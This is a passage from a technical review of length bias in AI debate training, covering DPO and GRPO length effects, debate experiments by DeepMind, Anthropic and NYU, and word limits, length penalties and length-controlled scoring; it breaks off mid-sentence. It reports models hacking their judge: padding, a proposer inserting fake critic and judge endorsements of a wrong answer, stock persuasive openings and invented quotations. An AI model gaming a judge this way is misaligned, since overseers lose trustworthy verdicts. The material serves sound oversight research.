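A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose b is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. A 100-token text then gains 0.5 in implicit reward, and a 200-token text gains 1.0. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO itself sensitive to length, and its modified version of DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

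Training can amplify small differences in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on dialogue data in which preferred answers were only about 5% longer than rejected ones. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, the model's answers had almost doubled in length. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the original answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the model's own new answers. A judge that looks neutral about length on ordinary text could similarly favor longer arguments from a debater trained against it.

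GRPO has a different problem, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced to its standard formula. The formula gives every token in a response the same advantage, then divides by the number of tokens. If two losing critiques both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a critique of 100 tokens and −0.0025 in one of 400. Training therefore discourages each token less in the longer losing critique, but it encourages each token more in the shorter of two winning critiques. Many open-source versions of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also divide by length.

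Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard problems produce more wrong responses and so push length up until the model can solve most of them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) counters that good and bad responses roughly balance in each GRPO step, so the effect is small. It finds a stronger effect in a related method, GSPO, where good responses dominate and outputs get shorter. Weng and colleagues used GSPO, which may partly explain why their model's outputs grew so little.

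Removing the division doesn't make the method neutral either. According to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), averaging over all the tokens in a group gives more weight to whichever side is longer, winners or losers. *Cliff* (2026) concludes that when every token gets the same advantage, GRPO lengthens responses only if correct ones are already longer than incorrect ones. It calls GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of that correlation and infers that length alone cannot be exploited. That inference depends on a reward for correctness. In debate, a judge gives the reward, so the same mathematics would amplify any correlation between length and favourable verdicts, including one caused by verbosity bias.

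Finally, debaters may need more words. As a proposer improves, its obvious mistakes disappear and the critic has to explain subtler ones. Harder problems also need longer solutions. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on professional questions while other language models checked their answers. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, whichever model did the checking. The paper concludes that these data can't distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation.

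### Telling the causes apart

The most informative experiment changes only the reward, as Zhou did in a single-player setting. A Qwen3 model answered school-level maths problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts with DPO. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO.

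The effect on length differed between models. The wrong answers the Qwen judge accepted became shorter on average. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma model, judge hacking emerged in three of five runs, and in those runs the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Judge hacking can therefore occur without longer text, and longer text alone doesn't prove it.

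A proposer could train under the same two rewards. A critic needs a different control, because an answer key gives every critique of the same solution an identical reward. Researchers could reward the critic for correctly stating whether the solution is right, as Kenton and colleagues did in a side experiment on critics' abilities. If critiques grew longer only when the reward came from the judge's verdict, the judge would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because a critic that only has to say whether a solution is right has little reason to explain why.

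Researchers could isolate the algorithm's effect by assigning rewards at random. Critics would then learn nothing about the judge or mathematics, so any consistent growth in length would have to come from the algorithm. Researchers could also repeat the real training but treat length differently. GRPO's division by length applies to every token the model writes, including its hidden reasoning, while the judge's preference can act directly only on the visible turn. Growth in the visible turn alone would therefore point toward the judge.

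Researchers can test whether harder material explains the growth by having copies of the critic saved at different points in training critique the same set of old solutions, so that changes in the proposer can't affect the result. Later copies might still write more because they find more errors. To check this, researchers could condense the later critiques to the length of the earlier ones, keep every distinct claim, and submit both versions to the judge. If the condensed critiques won less often, the judge would be rewarding length or repetition rather than the claims.

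Each of these comparisons would need several training runs, because results can differ by random seed alone. Two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no judge hacking, and the five runs differed only in their seeds.

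## What happened to length when debaters were trained

Research teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and New York University have trained language models to debate. None set out to study length, and none published word counts for its debaters over the course of training. Only the DeepMind team reported that arguments grew longer, in preliminary runs that it described in a few sentences.

### The DeepMind experiment

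Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as the frozen judge and voted eight times on each debate. To check that the judge was the weaker model, they had it solve the problems itself, and it got 66.7% of the held-out ones right. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it.

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The team trained the model on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation, to measure its performance on material not used in training.

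For comparison, they also trained the model directly on the reference answers, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This run had no judge to exploit, so it gives a rough ceiling for what the other methods could achieve.

In the main debate runs, critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The proposer's solution had no limit in debate or in the baseline, and the researchers don't report how long solutions were.

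### Measuring how well the judge judges

Each verdict can be right or wrong in two ways. The judge can accept a right answer (a true positive, TP) or a wrong one (a false positive, FP), and it can reject a wrong answer (a true negative, TN) or a right one (a false negative, FN). Kenton and colleagues combined the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

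A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The figures below are invented and cover 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 70 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Fooled by the critic | 5 | 65 | 1 | 29 | 34% | 0.07 |

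The share of correct verdicts can be misleading. A judge that accepted all 100 solutions would be correct 70% of the time without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, and its MCC would count as 0. MCC also falls whether the critic or the proposer misleads the judge, which matters in debate because wordiness from each side pushes verdicts in opposite directions.

The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. That is a reasonable working definition, but the coefficient could also fall because an improving proposer makes subtler mistakes, which a weak judge may miss even if nobody is exploiting the judge. The coefficient also doesn't measure how a judge is exploited, so it can't show that length is the cause.

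### The runs without a word limit

In preliminary runs, critics had no length limit. Kenton and colleagues report that critiques grew substantially longer and that the critic quickly came to win on almost all prompts, which they attribute to verbosity bias in the judge. They add in their blog post on the work that the proposer's accuracy collapsed during training.

This is the most direct evidence that debate training can produce length exploitation, but it is thin. The paper doesn't report word counts, curves of length or win rate, or the number of runs. All its transcripts come from the baseline or from debates with a word limit, so readers can't see what a critique looked like without one. "Grew substantially" could mean a rise from 100 words to 300 or to 3,000.

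The explanation is plausible, though. In Soumik's tests, two larger models from the same family favoured padded answers. The researchers told their judge to ignore persuasive language and assess critiques critically, but their published instructions don't mention length. Once they limited critiques to 150 words, the critic no longer won nearly every debate, although it still dominated occasionally.

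The word limits worked, which shows that the critic needed room to win, but not that the judge was rewarding length itself. A critic can use extra room for several accusations, invented errors or insistence, and a word limit restricts all of these. To isolate length, the team would have had to pad or condense critiques without changing their claims, and it published no such test. The critic also had an advantage unrelated to length, since it wrote last and could tailor its attack to the solution.

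A reward near 0 for every solution would explain why the proposer stopped improving, but not necessarily why its accuracy collapsed. The proposer may have won its few remaining votes for reasons unrelated to correctness, and training may have reinforced those solutions. Alternatively, learning to write long attacks may have interfered with solving problems, since one network plays both roles. Kenton and colleagues mention this kind of interference as a general drawback of sharing a network, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

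Freezing the critic would also keep training from lengthening its critiques. The team tried frozen critics in other preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than with no critic. The critic apparently has to train alongside the proposer to be useful, so it can also learn the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They published little about the unlimited runs, so this conclusion is better read as their judgement from watching those runs than as a measured result.

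### Accuracy with limits in place

With limits on the critic, debate did better than the single-player baseline.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |
| Debate with limited critiques | 4 | 74.7% |
| Single-player baseline | 3 | 72.6% |

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points over the baseline, recovering about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and training on reference answers. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there was only one training run on reference answers.

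The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is safer than one that developers must stop at the right moment.

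Part of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the lower rate. Slower training could delay hacking with or without a critic. It explains the higher peak less well, since a slower run would be expected to reach the same peak later.

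The four debate runs were one for each word limit and one with a different critic prompt. The researchers pooled them after finding that accuracy changed similarly in all four. Since every run had a limit, the comparison shows how well limited debate works, but not how much accuracy would have been lost without a limit.

The critic also improved in a run with a 100-word limit. When the researchers matched players from that run against earlier and later opponents, the critic kept getting better at beating a fixed proposer for roughly the first quarter of training, and the proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through. Some of the critic's gains could still have come from writing more, say 100 words instead of 60, because the researchers didn't report how much of the limit critics used.

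More text in the transcript didn't always make the judge easier to fool. In one set of experiments, the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. This judge's MCC was more stable when it saw a critique than when it saw the solution alone, and a rebuttal from the proposer helped further. With both the critique and the rebuttal, its accuracy came close to the ordinary judge's with only a critique. Both turns had word limits, so the transcript grew by a fixed amount and each side got part of the added space.

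### Other signs of what the judge rewards

A smaller experiment may help explain why debaters could easily learn to exploit a judge's preference for length. The team trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The model trained on reference answers then did noticeably worse on new problems, whereas the single-player model's success at convincing the judge carried over better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A preference for long text would be such an error, so a critic that found it on a few problems could exploit it on all the others.

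In the other experiment, the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem, instead of judging one solution alone. The researchers hoped that seeing a right solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. The researchers concluded that the judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness, but didn't say what those grounds were. Length is an obvious candidate, because differences in length are easy to see side by side, but they didn't report the lengths of the winning and losing solutions.

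### Filler in solutions and shorter verdicts

The single-player proposer did learn to add text that contributed nothing to the solution. It wrote passages in the voice of the judge or critic that declared the work correct. According to Kenton and colleagues, about 90% of solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60% complete.

In one of the printed examples, a secretary types letters from a pile, always taking the top one. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumes that letter 9 is always the first typed after lunch, and gets 2⁷ = 128. This is wrong, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon.

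The text that follows the derivation in the solution is longer than the derivation itself. In it, an imaginary critic checks the steps and finds no flaws, and an imaginary judge calls the logic clean. The text ends in fragments about being confident and being rewarded, and the real judge accepted the answer.

Some of this filler echoes the researchers' prompt, which told the proposer that an opponent called Bob would scrutinise its work and that it had to be "exceptionally legible" to be rewarded. The baseline used this prompt even though it had no opponent. The fake critic may have worked because nobody could contradict it. In debate, where a real critic answered, the proposer didn't show this behaviour late in training.

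This was padding, but it isn't clear that its length persuaded the judge. A short false endorsement might have worked just as well. The team didn't publish a test that replaced the filler with neutral text of the same length, which would show whether the length or the endorsement mattered. It also didn't publish a count of words per solution, which would show whether solutions got longer overall.

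Over the baseline run, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its evaluations became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from its input. Perhaps the filler contained a finished evaluation that the judge repeated. In the letters example, the judge restates the proposer's steps in a few paragraphs and agrees with them. In a printed debate on another problem, it works through the algebra at great length before siding with the critic.

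Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the length of the judge's responses in ordinary debate. With the weakened judge, responses got shorter in every arrangement, including those with a critic. A developer could easily track response length without an answer key, and a steep fall would be a reason to look for hacking. It wouldn't prove hacking, because clearer and more accurate solutions also take less effort to check.

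### Anthropic's experiments in 2023

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. The model wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The winning argument was rewarded by the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument was penalized by the same amount. This makes the incentive stronger than a simple win or loss would, since a debater gains from every increase in the judge's confidence.

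At first, the reward also included a score from a preference model of the kind used in RLHF, and that score could have lengthened arguments on its own. Later training without it gave similar results.

Radhakrishnan's update mentions no limit on the length of an argument and reports no lengths. It does cover quotations, which a program checked against the text. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, while later versions of the debater beat earlier ones more often. The team would have added a penalty or a stricter limit if quoting had risen sharply or a debater had tried to quote the whole text. The rest of the argument could still have grown without anyone reporting it.

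The update includes three transcripts from the strongest debater, with arguments of roughly 200 to 400 words. In one of them, the argument for one answer is more than 50% longer than the argument for the other, so the judge could have favoured one of them for its length. There are no transcripts from the start of training to compare them with.

Radhakrishnan did find a different form of judge hacking. In early experiments with a frozen judge, the debater learned a stock opening for wrong answers. It conceded that the right answer might seem correct at first, then claimed that the text supported the wrong one. The judge favored this phrasing regardless of the evidence. The problem went away when the team began training the judge on the correct answers alongside the debater. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about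 67%.

An updated judge may have kept length under control in the same way, since training on correct answers would teach it to discount length when longer arguments were not right more often than shorter ones. But this training requires questions with known answers, which the DeepMind judge did not have and which a judge would also lack on the tasks debate is intended for.

### More evidence, and more repetition

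In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used similar questions with a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They first trained it on transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models, then against itself with a version of DPO that uses the judge's confidence as well as its preference between speeches. Each debater gave two speeches. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that they had trained on human verdicts and kept fixed while the debaters learned.

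From a tournament between versions, the researchers estimated that self-play training raised the model's win rate against the average version from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for improving it.

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. In consultancy, where the model had no opponent, the trained model quoted 70% less than the starting model, though this result was barely significant. Almost all (98%) of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech was already in its first. This repetition is a form of padding, since it adds words but almost no information. The consultant's success rate still rose from 36% to about 50%.

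Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that was not used in training. Debaters' success with the original judge correlated closely with their success with GPT-4o (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had learned tricks specific to one judge, while debaters had learned to argue in ways that persuade models more generally. However, debaters that exploited a bias shared by both judges would also succeed with both, and many models prefer longer text.

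The paper doesn't state a maximum speech length or report how long the speeches were. Output was probably cut off at a fixed length, because nearly all the speeches in the printed transcripts run to roughly 200 words and break off mid-sentence, whether they come from the original Llama model, the model before self-play or the fully trained one.

If so, the debaters had no way to win by writing more. DPO's tendency to lengthen outputs would hardly have mattered, because two speeches cut off at the same point barely differ in length. Training could change only the content of the speeches. In one debate, the model before self-play makes the same claim four times in a row until the text stops, while the trained model uses much of the same space for quotations.

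Some of those quotations were not useful evidence. In a debate about whether a character wanted a temporary or a permanent relationship, the trained debater quotes a long passage in which he kicks a broken elevator door and phones to complain. Elsewhere, it still repeats itself until the cut-off. The rise in the judge's accuracy shows that the extra quotation did more good than harm on average, but a count of quoted words does not distinguish passages like the elevator one from decisive evidence.

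In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model for debates with only one speech per side. The judge was as accurate as with two, even though the transcript was roughly half as long. The second speeches seem to have contained little that the judge needed.

### Did win rates rise with length?

In DeepMind's runs with no length limit, the critic's turns grew longer and its win rate rose, but without a curve showing both over training, it's impossible to say how closely they moved together. The critic might have been winning most debates before its turns became very long, in which case much of the later growth in length would have added little to its win rate.

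Elsewhere, debaters won more even though their turns had little or no room to grow. This was true of DeepMind's critic, which had a 100-word limit, and probably of the New York University debaters. So a rising win rate alone is not evidence of length exploitation. It is unknown whether the Anthropic debaters' arguments became longer, became shorter or stayed the same length during training.

The teams probably had the data to settle much of this. DeepMind could compare length with reward among the alternative critiques of each solution, which would show whether the judge favoured the longer critique when the solution, the proposer and the stage of training were the same. Arnesen and colleagues also collected 7,512 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds of training, and both speeches in a pair defended the same answer at the same point in a debate. Such comparisons wouldn't prove verbosity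 bias, but they would show how much a debater stood to gain by writing more, and whether that gain grew during training.

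## Word limits and length penalties

A developer who wants debaters to write briefly can ask them to, discard drafts that are too long, cut the text off, or deduct reward for extra words. These methods differ mainly in how well they keep limiting length once longer arguments start to win more often.

### Instructions, resampling and cut-offs

The simplest limit is an instruction in the debater's prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt includes a maximum word count and a note that a short paragraph takes about 100 words. It also instructs debaters not to end with a summary, a common kind of padding, because more rounds will follow.

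Models follow instructions about word limits only loosely, as Claude 2.1 did in Khan and colleagues' tournament. They can also ignore the limit when they have other instructions to follow. When another model gave a debater five points of feedback on its draft, the debater tried to act on all five and ignored its word limit. The researchers therefore restricted the feedback to two points and 150 words.

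Training can weaken an instruction further, because obeying it earns no reward. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The proposer's accuracy started low but rose to about the same peak as under ordinary instructions, and the researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win. A debater asked for 100 words would probably also learn to ignore the request if 300 words won more votes.

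Resampling doesn't rely on the debater to follow the word limit. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and rejected any argument outside the range of 70 to 150. They generated three candidates for each argument they needed, so choosing the best of 16 arguments meant generating 48 candidates at the start. If too few candidates fitted, the program filled the gap with rejected ones. It shortened those that were too long, but this couldn't fix those under 70 words. The program marked each shortened argument as truncated, and if it had cut through a quotation, it closed the quotation marks so that the fact-checking program could still verify what remained.

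Discarding drafts that exceeded the word limit worked well for Khan and colleagues because they did not train their debaters. In training, discarding these drafts gives the model no signal that they were too long, while a judge that favours length still rewards the longer of the permitted drafts. As a result, drafts are likely to get longer and exceed the limit more often. If half of all drafts fit the limit, all three candidates for an argument will be too long 12.5% of the time. If only one in five fits, all three will be too long 51% of the time, and the program will have to truncate about half of the arguments. The developer could give overlong drafts a low reward instead of discarding them, but that would amount to a length penalty.

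Cutting off each turn at a fixed number of tokens guarantees that none exceeds the maximum, but it can remove the most important part of an argument if the debater leaves that for the end. It also gives the debater no reason to finish early, since text beyond the cut-off isn't penalized. The speeches that Arnesen and colleagues printed show both problems, and many seem to run until the cut-off. A proposer would be affected most, because its final answer comes last. Under DeepMind's rules, a solution without a marked final answer receives a negative reward, so a correct solution could receive one just for being long.

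Tokens are also a poor substitute for words in mathematics, where a short equation can use as many tokens as a sentence of prose. If the cut-off applies to the model's whole output, a debater that reasons longer in private has less room to argue. A cap can also apply to the reasoning itself. Kenton and colleagues say that Wells and colleagues (2026) limited their debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens in a similar experiment, and that this weakened the debaters.

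### How large a penalty has to be

DeepMind combined an instruction with a penalty. The prompt told the critic in bold type not to exceed the limit, and the training program deducted reward in proportion to the excess:

reward = vote share − λ × excess length.

The excess length is the number of words above the limit, in hundreds, and is 0 for a turn within the limit. The constant λ is the amount subtracted from the score for every 100 extra words. Suppose the limit is 100 words and λ is 0.2. A critic that writes 160 words and wins six of the eight votes gets 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.63. The 60 extra words lower its score by 0.12, slightly less than the 0.125 it gets for each vote.

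The earlier model of the incentive shows how high λ has to be. It gives the chance of winning as P = σ(q + βd), where q stands for quality, d for extra length and β for the judge's preference for length. The slope of this curve gives the gain from writing slightly more, expressed per 100 words:

gain = β × P × (1 − P).

P × (1 − P) has a maximum of one quarter, when P is one half, so the gain per 100 words never exceeds β/4. If λ is above β/4, the penalty for padding beyond the limit is always larger than the gain, regardless of the argument's quality or how many words the debater adds.

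The table shows what happens with λ = 0.2 when a debater in an even contest goes 60 words over the limit.

| Judge's preference, β | Threshold, β/4 | Gain in win rate | Penalty | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.12 | +0.05 |

The same penalty thus stops padding with one judge but only limits it with another. With β = 1.2, the debater does best at about 110 words over the limit, where it wins 79% of debates. Beyond that, the penalty for each extra word outweighs the word's benefit.

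A penalty below the threshold can also look adequate when it isn't. Suppose that β is 1.2 and a critic wins 12% of debates at the limit. Adding 60 words raises its win rate by 10 percentage points but incurs a penalty of 0.12, so its reward falls slightly. If it adds 250 words, the penalty is 0.50, but its win rate rises by 61 points and its reward increases. A developer who tested only small excesses would conclude that the penalty worked. Training might also take a long time to find the larger gain if the critic rarely wrote that much.

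Kenton and colleagues don't report their value of λ or how often critics exceeded the limit, and nobody has published β for their judge. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the penalty alone would have been enough or whether the critic stayed brief partly because of the instruction in its prompt. Another team using the same penalty would have to find its own value of λ, for instance by padding some critiques, estimating β from the change in votes, and setting λ well above a quarter of that estimate.

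A very high λ discourages useful words as well as padding, because the penalty applies to both. With λ = 0.2, a critic still gains from adding 60 words if they explain an error well enough to win more than one additional vote. With λ = 2, the penalty for the same words would be 1.2, which is more than the critic could earn by winning every vote. But even a moderate penalty doesn't distinguish between words that win votes because they are informative and words that win votes because the judge likes length.

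The training algorithm can also change the effect of a penalty. Suppose that four critiques of a correct solution all lose by eight votes to none, and one of them is ten words too long. Their rewards differ only by the small length penalty. GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread, would discourage the longer critique as strongly as if it had lost a debate that the other three won. This might lead critics to write shorter critiques than the developer intended. It is unclear whether this happened at DeepMind, because the company used a proprietary algorithm.

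The penalty does not discourage length below the limit, so a judge with any preference for longer text still rewards the critic for using all its permitted words, whether or not the extra words add anything.

### The limits that DeepMind tested

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and did the same for the proposer's rebuttals in the three-turn version. They did not limit solutions or private reasoning. This made sense because the runs without a word limit had failed when the critic came to dominate, and because a proposer needs room to set out a derivation that a weaker judge can follow. However, it meant that only the critic discouraged padding in the solution.

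All three settings gave similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, and the debate runs differed from one another about as much as the baseline runs did. With only one run per setting, a large effect of the limit would probably have been noticeable, but a small one would not.

At 150 words, the critic still dominated occasionally, and it also became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language. The proposer's accuracy remained stable, so the more forceful critiques did not visibly harm the main result, but they may indicate that 150 words is close to the length at which the critic starts to win too easily. The researchers published no results for limits of 200, 300 or 500 words, so nobody knows where between 150 words and no limit the training fails.

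A judge can favor longer arguments and still produce similar results at 50 and 150 words. In the earlier invented example, a critic won 30% of debates with 100 words against a judge with β = 0.4. The same critic would win 26% with 50 words and 34% with 150. That difference might hardly affect the proposer's accuracy, even though the critic would win 96% of debates with 1,100 words under the same judge. A limit can work by keeping the critic in a range where length makes little difference.

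The team also tried to control the form of the proposer's solution, but only in the single-player setting. It told the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, and deducted reward for breaking the format. This was meant to give the judge a series of small claims that were easy to check. But accuracy improved more slowly than in the baseline, peaked lower and then fell faster, and the judge's verdicts deteriorated more severely.

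Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format diverted the model's capacity from mathematical reasoning, but they didn't analyse these solutions in detail. Their experiment changed both the layout and the length of each step, so we can't tell which did the harm. They describe no limit on the number of steps, so a proposer could still have written a long solution by adding steps. A critic might also have made the format useful by naming the exact step that failed. The result is a reason to be careful about limiting solutions, but it provides little evidence about limits on critiques.

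### Room to explain an error

A short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues describe this as the main drawback of their limits, and they worry in their blog post that a judge could accept flawed solutions because the critic couldn't make a substantive objection, though they did not measure how often this happened. Accepting flawed solutions could do serious damage because it rewards the proposer for making mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats this as worse than rejecting correct solutions, which only withholds a deserved reward. In the pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, a benefit that could shrink if a limit kept critics from making good objections.

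One reply is that a critic needs to expose only one decisive flaw, and 100 words should be enough for that. A transcript that Kenton and colleagues print offers a test. The problem concerns three positive numbers, x, y and z, and two sums:

E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z.

The sums add up to 8, and the question is how small their product can be. The proposer observes that the three fractions in E multiply to 1 and must be the roots of the equation

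t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0.

For this equation to have three different real roots, its curve has to turn twice, which requires E to be greater than about 3.62. The proposer assumes E can equal this bound and gets a minimum product of about 15.86. But exceeding the bound is necessary but not sufficient. The smallest possible value of E is about 3.81, and the true minimum product is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

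The critic had a 100-word limit and used about 75 words. It said that E can't equal the proposer's bound because the equation would then have only one real root instead of three positive ones. This is correct and decisive, but the critic gave no proof, so the judge had to work out why it was true. At the bound, the curve never turns downward, so it could have three real roots only if all three were the same. Since they multiply to 1, each would equal 1, and E would be 3, not the bound of 3.62.

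The judge found this argument fairly early in a very long response. It then tried to calculate the true minimum, failed, and ruled against the proposer because the claimed value was impossible. The critic identified the error within the 100-word limit and, with some trimming, could have included the missing proof, which takes about 40 words.

Other errors are just as easy to expose. In the example about the secretary's letters, the proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. A critic could have refuted this in a sentence or two. If letters 2 and 5 are waiting and the boss brings letter 9 after the secretary types letter 5, the order is 5, 9, 2, which the proposer didn't count. Objections to programs can often be just as short, and critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could give the judge an input on which the code fails.

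But the inequality example favours the reply. The researchers printed it to illustrate an effective critique under a word limit, and the judge was able to check the objection at length. The weakened judge, with no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response, could hardly have done the same. A short critique leaves the judge to work out some of the explanation, so the limit matters more as the judge gets weaker, which is a problem for a method meant to help weak judges supervise strong models.

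The reply also works only if exposing a flaw settles the debate. In DeepMind's version, the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a real mistake can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge or critic that finds faulty reasoning may therefore have to solve the problem independently. The critic of the inequality solution avoided this because its objection ruled out the proposer's answer. If an objection shows only that a step is unjustified, the critic may need to present a complete alternative solution, which often won't fit into 100 words. On tasks such as judging the quality of an essay or the design of a program, there may be no decisive flaw, only many small weaknesses that matter together.

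A separate experiment suggests that critics can assess solutions better than they can convey those assessments to the judge. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that its first assessment was too hard to change. Lack of space is another possible cause, but they didn't report comparing word limits in this experiment.

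### More turns instead of longer ones

A developer can give the critic 100 words and the proposer 100 to reply, instead of giving the critic 200. The transcript grows by the same amount, but neither side can write more than the other, and the proposer gets a chance to correct false accusations.

With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found that a critique improved both the reliability of the verdicts and the proposer's accuracy compared with no debate, and that adding a rebuttal improved both further. The weakened judge's reliability with a rebuttal started lower than the ordinary judge's with a critique alone, but declined at about the same rate. The researchers think a rebuttal didn't help the ordinary judge because its verdicts were already quite reliable.

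A rebuttal probably helped because the weakened judge was easy to mislead. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution or claim that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. A rebuttal gives the proposer a simple way to expose them.

One printed debate illustrates how this might work. The problem asks for numbers x and y such that y is three quarters of x and x^y equals y^x. The proposer solves it correctly. The critic finds no error, so it tells the judge to look carefully at the proposer's derivative and at the intervals where a function rises and falls. The proposer replies in under 100 words that the derivative is standard and correct, and the judge rules in its favour. However, the judge's only stated reasons are that the calculation is right and that the critique offers no valid challenge. It might have reached the same verdict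 without the rebuttal, so the example does not prove the idea.

Adding a rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word. The judge was told to ignore who spoke last, but judges don't always follow such instructions. Some of the benefit may have come from the proposer's position, which would offset the critic's earlier advantage of writing last. Adding a second, equally short critique after the rebuttal would help to separate the effect of position from the effect of the rebuttal's content.

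In experiments without training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared full debates with debates that had only opening statements. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic's opening provided almost all the benefit and took less compute than a full debate. The paper leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training. They could well matter more there, because critics that have never trained against the judge have had no chance to learn which bluffs it accepts.

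Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their weak judges did worse after the second round, which seems to contradict DeepMind's result. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Each of Khan and colleagues' rounds gave both sides new material from a story the judge couldn't read, while DeepMind added a single reply to an objection about a solution the judge could see. Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds, so that debaters could criticise their opponents in the second and defend themselves in the third.

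Human judges may value further turns more. Of the 16 who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. But in 26% of the wrong verdicts that people gave in debates, the researchers found that the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent. Poor choice of evidence contributed to 67%. More turns would help with the inadequate responses only if debaters used them to answer objections.

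Adding a turn also slows training. DeepMind's method trains one randomly chosen turn per problem, so adding a rebuttal cuts the solution's share of training from about half to a third, even though the solution is the only turn the developers intend to keep.

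## Scoring that adjusts for length

Length-controlled scoring adjusts the judge's verdict instead of imposing a word limit on debaters. It estimates what the judge would have decided if both texts had been equally long. Researchers developed it to rank chatbots, after developers found that wordier models scored better.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The chatbot under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the chatbot's response is better, and the chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

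To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a regression to the judge's preferences. In slightly simplified notation, it is

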